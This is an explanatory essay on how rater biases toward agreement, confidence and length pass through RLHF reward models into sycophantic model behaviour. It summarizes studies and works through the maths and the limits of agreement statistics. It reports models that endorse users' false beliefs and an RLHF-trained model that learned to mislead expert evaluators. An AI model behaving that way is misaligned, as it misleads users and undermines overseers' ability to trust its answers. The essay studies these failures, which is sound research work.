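The covariance, taken over the starting model's answers, is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger multipliers than correcting ones, and training then increases sycophancy. If agreeing answers tend to have smaller multipliers, training reduces it. The formula also applies to length or any other bounded attribute.

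When optimization is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change in agreement is roughly β times the covariance between A and the reward. For answers that either agree or correct, that covariance is positive whenever agreeing answers have the higher average reward, so the direction of change depends only on which average is higher.

The starting model matters too. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 0.3 above every correcting one. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.3β):

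| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 82% | 95% |
| 10% | 13% | 33% | 69% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 4.3% | 17% |

Shapira and colleagues note that training has little to amplify if the starting model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes. The bottom row supports this at β = 1. But at β = 10, a model that agreed with the false belief in one of every hundred answers before training agrees in one of every six afterward.

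The gap of 0.3 is also the long wrong answer's lead in the earlier example. If the starting model writes the two answers equally often, the top row shows how often the trained model writes the wrong one. At β = 1 it does so 57% of the time, the same as the share of raters who chose that answer, and at β = 10 it does so almost always. If the reward had reflected only quality, the trained model would have written the correct answer 99% of the time.

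With more labels, the trained model produces the wrong answer more reliably. At β = 10, the interval from 100 labels implies that the model writes the wrong answer between 27% and 99.9% of the time. With 10,000 labels, that range narrows to between 93% and 97%.

Best-of-N sampling has a similar formula. Let U be an answer's reward quantile, the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than it does. An answer wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1), and the change in agreement is

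$$N \times \text{Cov}\left(A,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

Agreement again rises if agreeing answers are more common near the top of the reward ranking. But best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, not their size. If half of the model's answers agree with the user and every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, the selected answer agrees 75% of the time with two draws and 94% with four, whether the scores differ by 0.3 or 0.003. Even a slight bias can have a large effect if it determines which answers rank highest. The best-of-N formula is also exact, whereas the one for reinforcement learning describes an ideal that real training only approximates.

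### Which choices produce the gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to raters using mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Their bias statistic B is the average log-odds, over such pairs, that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The −0.3 in the earlier example is this log-odds for a single pair, with the sign reversed.

Their Theorem 4 covers preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can represent exactly. The proof shows that the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones equals B, so agreeing answers earn more on average if and only if B is positive. Together with the result for weak optimization, this links the raters to the trained model, because when B is positive, a little training against that reward makes the model more sycophantic.

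Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, so Theorem 5 allows for error. If the actual and predicted win rates on mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and they differ by ε on average, then

$$\text{reward gap} \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

Suppose the win rates lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average. The correction is 0.02/0.09 ≈ 0.22, so for a bias of 0.3 the theorem guarantees a reward gap of at least about 0.08. If the predictions are off by 3 points, the correction exceeds 0.3 and the theorem doesn't guarantee any gap.

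One of their counterexamples shows that the allowance is necessary. Among its four answers, b beats d, d beats c and c beats b, each more often than not. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. B favours agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward favours correction by 0.07.

A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive B either. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mildly flattering and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth endorses something dangerous and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the flattering answers and −4.60 for the dangerous ones, which average −0.09. Agreeing answers get a lower average reward than corrections because a few strong objections outweigh many weak preferences.

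In this example, that reversal protects only against very weak optimization. Under stronger optimization, the average reward is a poor guide to behaviour. At β = 1 and an even starting split, the trained model agrees with the user 57% of the time, because training has made flattering answers more common. Training has also almost eliminated the dangerous answers, but they were few to begin with.

Rare answers can also reverse the effect in the other direction. Shapira and colleagues describe a case where every agreeing answer has a reward of 1 and most corrections have a reward of 0, but a few corrections score far higher. If 1% of the corrections score 5, agreement rises from 50% to 60% at β = 0.5, falls back to 52% at β = 1 and drops to 3% at β = 2, where the high-scoring corrections take up almost all of the probability. The sign of the raters' bias is therefore not enough to predict the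 effect of strong optimization.

The theorems about raters also assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. Shapira and colleagues list these assumptions as limitations, since a real reward model learns from finite data and may have errors of its own that change the result. But unlimited data is the most favourable case for collecting more preferences, so if the reward is still biased then, the bias can't come from a shortage of comparisons.

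### Why covering both sides of a debate doesn't help

A developer might hope to cancel raters' preference for agreement by balancing the data. Suppose raters tend to prefer whichever answer agrees with the user. Suppose also that half the prompts come from users who believe raising the minimum wage destroys jobs, and half from users who believe it doesn't.

Balancing the prompts removes a bias towards one side but not a bias towards agreement. An answer that predicts job losses wins half of the comparisons and loses the other half, so it gains no reward from its position on wages. But the answer that agrees with the view in the prompt has the advantage in every comparison. B is positive for prompts on both sides, so its average is also positive.

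A reward model may learn the preference for agreement even more clearly from balanced data. If all the users believed that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, the model could fit the raters' choices equally well by rewarding that conclusion or by rewarding agreement with the user. If some users believed the opposite, only rewarding agreement would fit. The wider coverage that separates length from accuracy here separates agreement from any particular conclusion, so the model learns the bias as a general rule.

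*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites 2025 work in which models endorsed both sides of moral conflicts, depending on whose perspective the prompt presented. A reward for agreement would produce this pattern, though the finding doesn't show that the raters caused it.

### A test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's opinion to questions from public trivia and common-misconception benchmarks. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer in the form "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenged an answer the model had already given and asked whether it was sure.

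A language model wrote 128 answers to each prompt, 64 with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user's view had the higher average score. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested a new one, and the rates were similar across the three reward models.

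The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, and the theory predicts that optimization will reduce sycophancy on those prompts. To test this, Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by the sign of their reward gap and applied best-of-N sampling to ordinary answers from a different language model. As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. That language model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

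The best-of-N result supports the link between reward and behaviour. Part of it follows almost automatically, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But the test also shows that a gap measured on purpose-written answers predicts the selection among ordinary ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, draws a similarly limited conclusion from the work: the direction of change depends on the bias in the comparison data, and RLHF doesn't increase sycophancy in every case.

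The experiment is weaker evidence for the link between raters and reward. Shapira and colleagues didn't calculate B from human choices, so the experiment can't show that raters caused the 30% to 40%. The comparison also didn't control for length or tone. The agreeing answers may have sounded more encouraging or less hesitant than the corrections, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for that style. A few prompts have no factually correct answer, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

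The similar rates among the three reward models may not extend to others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often a reward model that had preferred the right answer switched to a wrong one that the user suggested. Across five reward models, the rate ranged from 22% to 55% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 12% to 58% on a set of plausible-sounding wrong answers. Differences this large mean that the choice of reward model and training data matters, though none of the five was immune.

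Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, but they tested neither this conjecture nor the penalty.

### Raters who shift together

The b in the formula for the raters' log-odds could depend on their working conditions rather than reflect a permanent taste. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters who spend long periods with distressing material may come to prefer answers that acknowledge emotion at once, validate it without conditions and delay practical advice. Unlike sycophancy, this preference wouldn't require the answer to endorse any of the user's beliefs.

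Such raters can shift in the same direction even if they work independently. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, the shift from 50–50 to 53–47 changes the reward gap by only 0.12. But at β = 10, that change multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 3.3, which turns an even starting split into 77 to 23.

Correlation between raters would make this shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters who give one label each and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Those labels carry as much information as 48 independent ones. A 95% interval for the share of raters who choose an answer would be about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 3 points for 1,000 independent labels. A 3-point shift would be too small to detect with the correlated labels and borderline with the independent ones. Breaking up the groups would narrow the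 interval, but the average would still be 53% if everyone remained under the same strain.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but provide no data, so these numbers are only illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Some of those workers may also rank answers for reward models, but public sources don't show how many do, or whether the work changes their preferences.

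A proposed pilot would compare three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, on 200 prompts about subjects such as grief, loneliness and neutral facts. If the hypothesis is right, the strongest emotional validation should appear in answers about distress, while a general preference for warmth would affect every subject. But a developer might deliberately train a model to respond to grief this way, so even a clear pattern wouldn't identify the cause. To identify it, researchers would need either records of individual raters' choices and exposure over time, which companies hold, or an experiment that varies the raters' conditions.

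## Evidence that raters favour confident, long and agreeable answers

The argument so far depends on most raters erring in the same direction. Most of the evidence for this comes from preference datasets, which pool many people's choices, and very different groups of raters can produce the same pooled figure. If the longer answer wins 56% of comparisons, every rater may be choosing it 56% of the time, or one rater in eight may always choose it while the others ignore length.

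A reward model learns the same gap from both groups, about 0.24 in favour of the longer answer. A developer could remove the second group's preference for length by dropping an eighth of its raters, but the first group has no subset of raters whose removal would have this effect. Telling the groups apart requires records of each rater's choices. Without them, a study can show that the average label has a tendency, but not that most raters share it, which is a stronger claim. Showing that either kind of tendency is a mistake also requires a gold label.

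### Confident answers and missed errors

The best evidence of raters choosing wrongly concerns tone. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, following instructions that raters could not see. One instruction was to respond cautiously, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another was to respond authoritatively and persuasively. Two more were to use simple or complex language.

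Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. A change of tone might also change how many errors an answer actually contained, so the three researchers checked 300 answers themselves and used their verdicts as an expert standard. The table shows how often each group found a factual error or an inconsistency with the material in the prompt.

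| Instruction on tone | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, experts | Inconsistencies, crowd | Inconsistencies, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd missed errors in every condition, but far more in assertive answers, where it reported factual errors at only 9% of the experts' rate, compared with 57% for cautious answers. It also ranked the three conditions by factual errors in the opposite order to the experts, who found the fewest in cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Simple or complex wording made no significant difference to how many errors the crowd reported, so the effect seems to come from confidence rather than style in general.

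The expert figures come from only about 60 answers per instruction. The 12-point difference between the experts' rates for cautious and assertive answers could be chance, because a 95% interval around it would just include zero. The growth in the gap between crowd and experts, from 5 points to 22, is somewhat less likely to be chance. The experts also designed the study, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' ratings are not strictly unbiased.

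This study comes closer than most to showing a failure that most raters share. Several crowdworkers judged each answer, and Hosking and colleagues kept the most common verdict. When that verdict missed an error, at least half of the people who judged the answer had missed it. But the published results aren't broken down by rater, so we can't tell how many individuals a confident tone influences.

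To measure preference separately from error detection, a different group rated the answers from 1 to 5 by how happy they would be to receive them. They gave cautious answers the lowest scores and assertive ones slightly higher scores than the baseline. Across all answers, assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that assertiveness may raise the ratings, or good answers may sound more assured.

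Raters also seem to give little weight to errors that others find. In an earlier experiment on 900 outputs, one group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error and another gave overall scores. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less, although they matter more to anyone who relies on a summary.

One of Hosking and colleagues' attention checks suggests that asking raters about accuracy separately would only partly solve this. In the check, raters saw answers written for a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less true. Raters still marked these answers as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression apparently lowered their factuality ratings, and a confident tone may raise them.

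### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the longer answer was preferred in three public datasets. They then trained a language model on each dataset and measured how much of the increase in reward came from longer answers.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
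|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | Votes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | Automatic labels | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

To calculate the last column, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all of the improvement came from writing longer answers.

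Raters in WebGPT had only a modest preference for length, choosing the longer answer 55.7% of the time. But optimization can turn a small preference into a strong one. A 55.7% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.23 between the longer and shorter answers. If a reward model learned only this gap, and the starting model wrote a longer and a shorter answer equally often, ideal training at β = 10 would produce the longer one 91% of the time.

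The middle columns of the table don't show whether the preference was a mistake. A high win rate for longer answers can come from how a dataset's builders produced the answers. RLCD had the strongest tendency towards length, yet it used no raters. Its creators generated the losing answers by giving a language model prompts such as a request for unhelpful output, and those answers were more often the shorter ones.

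Singhal and colleagues also trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, a panel of AI judges preferred the resulting model to the starting one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets, the length reward did one percentage point better than ordinary RLHF.

Some of the judges' apparent preference for length in this result may be a preference for useful detail. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the starting WebGPT model and kept the longest, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, even though answers chosen this way were longer on average than those of the model trained on length. They suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged padding and repetition, so the easiest way for the trained model to write more was to be more descriptive.

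Another experiment removed length as a clue by discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The WebGPT reward model's accuracy at predicting held-out choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The Stack reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, so it had learned something besides length. Part of each drop may come from having fewer comparisons to learn from.

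None of these figures describes individual raters. WebGPT is the only one of the three datasets with hired annotators, and 55.7% is an average over all their choices. Hosking and colleagues also found that, on average, their crowdworkers gave longer answers higher scores until repetition became a problem.

### Agreement with the user

Whether an answer agrees with the user is harder to measure than its length, and it tends to occur together with other qualities. An agreeable answer may also be friendlier, or simply correct. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tried to separate these qualities in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They asked GPT-4 to compare each pair of answers on 23 features, including which was more truthful, more empathetic, more authoritative or closer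 to the user's beliefs. Then they predicted the human choice from all the features together:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. α is the weight on that feature inferred from the choices. This is the earlier split between quality and a spurious attribute, but with 23 attributes instead of one.

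The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, and under some conditions authoritativeness was stronger, which fits the evidence on confident answers. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, but with truthfulness and the other features held equal, raters tended to choose the answer that agreed with the user.

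The regression pools all the crowdworkers, so it shows only a tendency in the average label. It also treats agreement with a true belief the same as agreement with a false one. GPT-4's judgements of truthfulness should account for some of that difference, but only to the extent that they are correct.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer study done at Meta, addresses the second limit. It uses three datasets: HH-RLHF, votes by users of the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and separately judged whether the user's claim was valid. On 299 test answers, the grader matched the majority verdict of three researchers 92% of the time.

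| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, Community Alignment. This preference is about as strong as the one for longer answers in WebGPT. Results from two other AI graders also showed a preference for the more agreeable answer in all three datasets, and it was again weakest in Community Alignment.

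Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. When users made valid factual claims, the margin in favour of agreement was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because annotators generally prefer agreement.

The margins for invalid claims are the better test of that explanation. On invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the more agreeable answer won by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but lost by 2.3 in Community Alignment. These margins suggest that Shapira and colleagues' measure of raters' bias towards agreement, B, can differ in sign between datasets.

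How much the subject mattered to the user had no consistent effect either. From low to high stakes, the margin for agreeable answers rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The datasets have different raters, prompts and instructions, so we can't tell which of these caused the differences. But the comparison does count against the idea that nearly everyone who rates AI answers prefers agreement to the same degree, especially as the preference almost vanishes in Community Alignment.

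Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may have good reason to reward agreement, but the reward model may still learn a general association between agreement and reward. The model then has trouble separating agreement from correctness, just as it has trouble separating length from accuracy when nearly every long answer is also the accurate one.

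### Five votes on each misconception

Another of Sharma and colleagues' experiments better tests whether raters err together, because several people judged the same pair. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each, a language model wrote one paragraph that refuted the misconception and another that argued for it. To make each false paragraph persuasive, they selected the highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts. Five crowdworkers chose between the two paragraphs in each pair without looking anything up, giving 1,330 choices.

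The crowdworkers usually preferred the true paragraph, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by the probability that the language model Claude 2 assigned to each claim being true, and looked at both the average choice and the majority of five. They suggest that aggregating more people's preferences could improve a reward model. By Condorcet's theorem, this would help only with misconceptions that most people recognise as false. Sharma and colleagues accept that removing sycophancy with non-expert feedback alone may be difficult.

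The prompts attributed these misconceptions to someone else, so the crowdworkers could not have chosen the false paragraph because it flattered them. Their mistake is closer to trusting the invented court ruling. Sharma and colleagues expected independent raters to be more reliable than users judging answers to their own claims. The experiment was small, and they describe it as a proof of concept in which a few of the supposed misconceptions may be true.

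The reward model for Claude 2 made similar mistakes. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the false paragraph 45% of the time. It also preferred a persuasive false paragraph to a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. Some of that preference is for a fuller answer, so length, confidence and agreement can all favour the same wrong answer.

The difference between Claude 2's reward model and a perfect one was clearer when they chose among thousands of answers. Sharma and colleagues prompted a language model to argue for misconceptions, then used each reward model to select the best of 4,096 answers. Claude 2's reward model selected a false answer for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A model that always preferred the truth still did so for about 25%, because some sets of answers contained no true one.

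Even so, answers selected with Claude 2's reward model were more truthful than unselected answers. Sharma and colleagues also found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Raters' preferences can therefore explain only part of the behaviour. But if the reward model had strongly discouraged sycophancy, training should have removed it, and it did not.

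### When the raters are the users

Unlike Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers, users who click a thumb up or down are rating answers that agree or disagree with them personally. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people's reactions to sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions of an AI model that advised them on conflicts with other people. In both studies that measured these reactions, people rated the sycophantic version higher for quality and trust, and said they were more likely to use it again.

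The same advice also made people less willing to repair the conflict. One possible reason is that the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and that person's perspective significantly less often, though the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. If good advice is advice that helps the user settle the dispute, then users rated the worse advice higher, and a company that trained on such ratings would reward the worse advice.

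The paper argues from its results that anyone can be susceptible, not just vulnerable or technologically naive people. If so, most users would share the preference. But a higher average rating for one version doesn't establish this, since a large effect on some people and none on others could produce the same average.

### Answers trained to win approval

All of these studies treat the answers as fixed, but RLHF changes them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined whether this makes raters err more often. The researchers used questions from QuALITY, a question-answering dataset, and programming tasks from APPS, because a computer can check both kinds of answer. They recruited experts from universities and the freelancing site Upwork to judge a language model's answers from before and after RLHF.

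If training only made the model better, human approval and correctness would rise together. If it taught the model to sound right, approval would rise faster than correctness, and people would accept a larger share of its wrong answers. The researchers calculated that share using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in the difficulty of the questions it got wrong could not explain the result.

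The paper concludes that RLHF made the model more misleading on both tasks. Another round of comparisons to fix the reward model would normally use answers from the trained model. If those answers are harder to judge, the new labels may contain more shared errors than the old ones. However, the error rates pool all the evaluators, so they don't show whether the same wrong answers misled most of them.

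### What recent reward models still prefer

The experiments of 2023 and 2024 used models now several generations old, and developers have since worked to remove the better-known biases. *One Bias After Another* found that some of these biases remain. Of the five reward models it tested, four ranked near the top of a public leaderboard and one dated from 2023.

To test how reward models react to uncertainty, the researchers added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer and left the wrong one plain. A good reward model might reasonably prefer a plain correct answer to a hesitant one, but it should prefer both to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, with a loss of 9.4 points for the oldest model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the newer ones. The oldest model may have lost less simply because it started with lower accuracy, since it did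 little better than chance on some tasks.

On multiple-choice questions in grade-school mathematics, the model that led the leaderboard scored a plain wrong answer above a hesitant correct one 73.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hesitant one higher in fewer than 1% of cases. This bias towards plain answers depended little on whether a model got the question right. The four newer models almost always scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hesitant version, even on mathematics questions they had got wrong. There were exceptions on other kinds of questions. On one set of general-knowledge questions, a newer model scored hesitant wrong answers above plain ones 63% of the time.

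These models also still tend to agree with the user. Across all the benchmarks combined, they switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one between 24% and 63% of the time. The oldest model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58%. That model also accepted correct suggestions almost every time, so much of its score seems to have depended on what the user had proposed. The preference for long answers has changed more, and several of the newer models now penalise length.

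These results describe reward models, not the people whose choices trained them. The penalty for hesitation is consistent with crowdworkers trusting assertive answers and disliking cautious ones, but the researchers did not examine the labels used to train each model. Their tests also used questions with known answers, while much of raters' work involves advice, explanation and style, where no gold label exists to show that a confident answer was wrong.

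## Why agreement between raters cannot show a bias they all share

Without gold labels, people usually check preference data by measuring how often raters agree. Frequent disagreement can expose careless raters or unclear instructions. But raters who share a bias often agree because of it, so high agreement doesn't show that they are right.

### What agreement statistics measure

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) distinguishes reliable labels, which different people assign consistently, from valid labels, which capture the truth. When two raters disagree, either one of them is wrong or the labelling scheme doesn't suit the data, so validity requires reliability. But reliable labels aren't necessarily valid, because two raters can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

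The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high by chance when a label is rare. For *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of wording that triggers cognitive biases in news readers, two annotators looked for appeals to the bandwagon effect in 50 articles and agreed on 45 (90%). But one had marked only three articles and the other four, and two people marking that few at random would agree on about 87%.

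Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here A_o is the observed agreement, and A_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators' 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.23.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

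$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, given how often the raters as a group used each label. Alpha works with any number of raters, tolerates missing labels, and can weight disagreements by their size. On a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", a developer can treat disagreement about whether A or B is better as more serious than disagreement about how much better it is. For plain win-or-loss labels on many comparisons, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss's kappa, which averages agreement over all pairs of raters.

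Chance agreement is easy to calculate for most preference data. If the interface shuffles the two answers, each rater picks the one shown first about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. On that basis, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, had three annotators relabel 160 comparisons from HH-RLHF, with extra options for marking both answers as good or both as bad. Fleiss's kappa ranged from fair (above 0.2) to moderate (above 0.4).

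Computational linguists have often taken a kappa of 0.8 as a guarantee that labels are fit for use, and tolerated anything above 0.67. Agreement also affects which raters and labels a project keeps. According to *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023), emotion researchers mostly judge annotators by comparing them with others on the same task, and some have removed labels that agree poorly with the rest. In *Position*, a paper on whether annotators' responses reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar practice in RLHF, where developers filter out comparisons with high disagreement or give them less weight.

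### Two pairs of raters with the same kappa

Suppose two raters each pick the longer answer 90% of the time, independently of each other and of which answer is better. Both pick the longer answer in 81% of comparisons and both pick the shorter one in 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. If the answers appear in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so the raters' kappa is (0.82 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.64.

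Now suppose two careful raters each pick the better answer 90% of the time. Both are right in 81% of comparisons and both are wrong in 1%, so their agreement is also 82% and their kappa is also 0.64. If the longer answer is better in 60% of comparisons, the two pairs compare as follows:

| | Length-led raters | Careful raters |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Each rater right when the longer answer is better | 90% | 90% |
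| Each rater right when the shorter answer is better | 10% | 90% |
| Each rater right overall | 58% | 90% |

No other statistic based on the votes alone could separate the pairs, because in both pairs the raters agree on the answer shown first in 41% of comparisons, agree on the answer shown second in 41%, and disagree in the other 18%. Asking each rater the same questions again wouldn't help either, because length-led and careful raters would both repeat their own choices 82% of the time.

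When the answers' lengths are recorded, they do reveal a difference, with length-led raters choosing the longer answer 90% of the time and careful raters 58%. But if the longer answer were better in every comparison, careful raters would choose it 90% of the time too. The 90% figure therefore suggests bias only to someone who already has some idea of how often the longer answer is better.

This problem extends beyond length. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) warns that annotators can agree on an interpretation that the guidelines' author didn't intend, and that a homogeneous group may miss problems a more diverse one would notice. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) adds that in AI for education, high agreement may only reflect shared heuristics.

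### When disagreement has a pattern

Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), tested whether a kappa of 0.8 makes data safe for training. They simulated 3,000 items for which they knew the correct labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, producing 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000. They scored it against both the corrupted labels, which are all that a real project would have, and the correct ones.

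When the simulated coders made random errors, the network scored better against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, even at very low kappas, because random errors contain no pattern to learn. When a coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. At lower kappas, this made its measured performance misleadingly high, because the test labels contained the same overuse.

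The level of kappa below which the scores could be misleading depended on how strongly the items' features predicted the correct label. If the relationship was very strong, the scores were misleading only when kappa was below about 0.55. If it was moderate or strong, they could be misleading within the range that researchers usually tolerate, and if it was weak, even above 0.8. The dataset's size didn't markedly affect the results.

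Data with a low kappa can therefore still be useful, which may help explain why developers get good results from preference labels with a kappa near 0.46. In these simulations, heavier overuse at least lowered kappa, which gave some warning. A bias towards a visible feature such as length may give no such warning, because it leads raters to make the same mistakes on the same comparisons.

Reidsma and Carletta advise researchers to look for patterns in coders' disagreements. They suggest taking only the items on which two coders disagree and checking whether one coder's label predicts the other's. It would if, for example, one coder often mistook rhetorical questions for yes/no questions and the other labelled them correctly. They acknowledge that the test can miss some patterns. It also can't work in this form when raters choose between two answers, because whenever two raters disagree, one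 rater's choice determines the other's. A developer could instead check whether disagreements depend on length, but this would find no pattern among the length-led raters, who disagree only when one of them slips at random.

Statistical models that adjust for individual raters face a similar limit. The many-facet Rasch model, for example, corrects exam results for strict examiners:

$$\text{log-odds of passing} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty} - \text{severity}$$

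If one examiner fails more candidates than colleagues who mark the same work, the model assigns that examiner a higher severity. But adding 1 to every examiner's severity and 1 to every candidate's ability leaves its predictions unchanged. Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting the average severity to zero. The model measures how strict examiners are relative to one another, so it can't show that all of them are too strict.

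Raters' preferences for length work the same way. Suppose a longer answer's length raises its log-odds of being chosen by 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for three raters. Their choices would be just as likely if the longer answer were better by 0.8 and the raters' biases were −0.1, 0 and 0.1. In *BAIT*, one annotator found appeals to negativity bias in 24 of the 50 articles and the other in only 11, apparently because they applied different thresholds. A model that estimates each rater's bias could detect that difference, but if both annotators had applied the same wrong threshold, their labels wouldn't have revealed it.

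A bias that changes over time is easier to find than a constant one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether raters' choices drift during a session or shift after a change in instructions. If strain alters raters' preferences, this check might detect it even when all the raters change together. It would not detect a constant preference for longer responses.

### How filtering and weighting can strengthen a bias

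Suppose four in five raters on a large panel are length-led and the rest are careful. When the longer answer is worse, 90% of the length-led raters and 10% of the careful ones still choose it, so it gets 74% of the votes. The majority therefore picks the longer answer in every comparison. Length-led raters agree with the majority 90% of the time, while careful raters agree with it only 58% of the time.

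A developer who removed the raters with the lowest agreement would remove the careful ones. The longer, worse answer would then get 90% of the votes instead of 74%, and its reward advantage would grow from 1.05 to 2.20.

Discarding disputed comparisons can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer gets two raters to vote on each comparison and keeps only the comparisons on which they agree. With two careful raters, label accuracy rises from 90% to 98.8%. With two length-led raters, accuracy rises only from 58% to 59.8%, but the share of labels that favour the longer answer rises from 90% to 98.8%. The higher share doubles the reward gap in favour of length.

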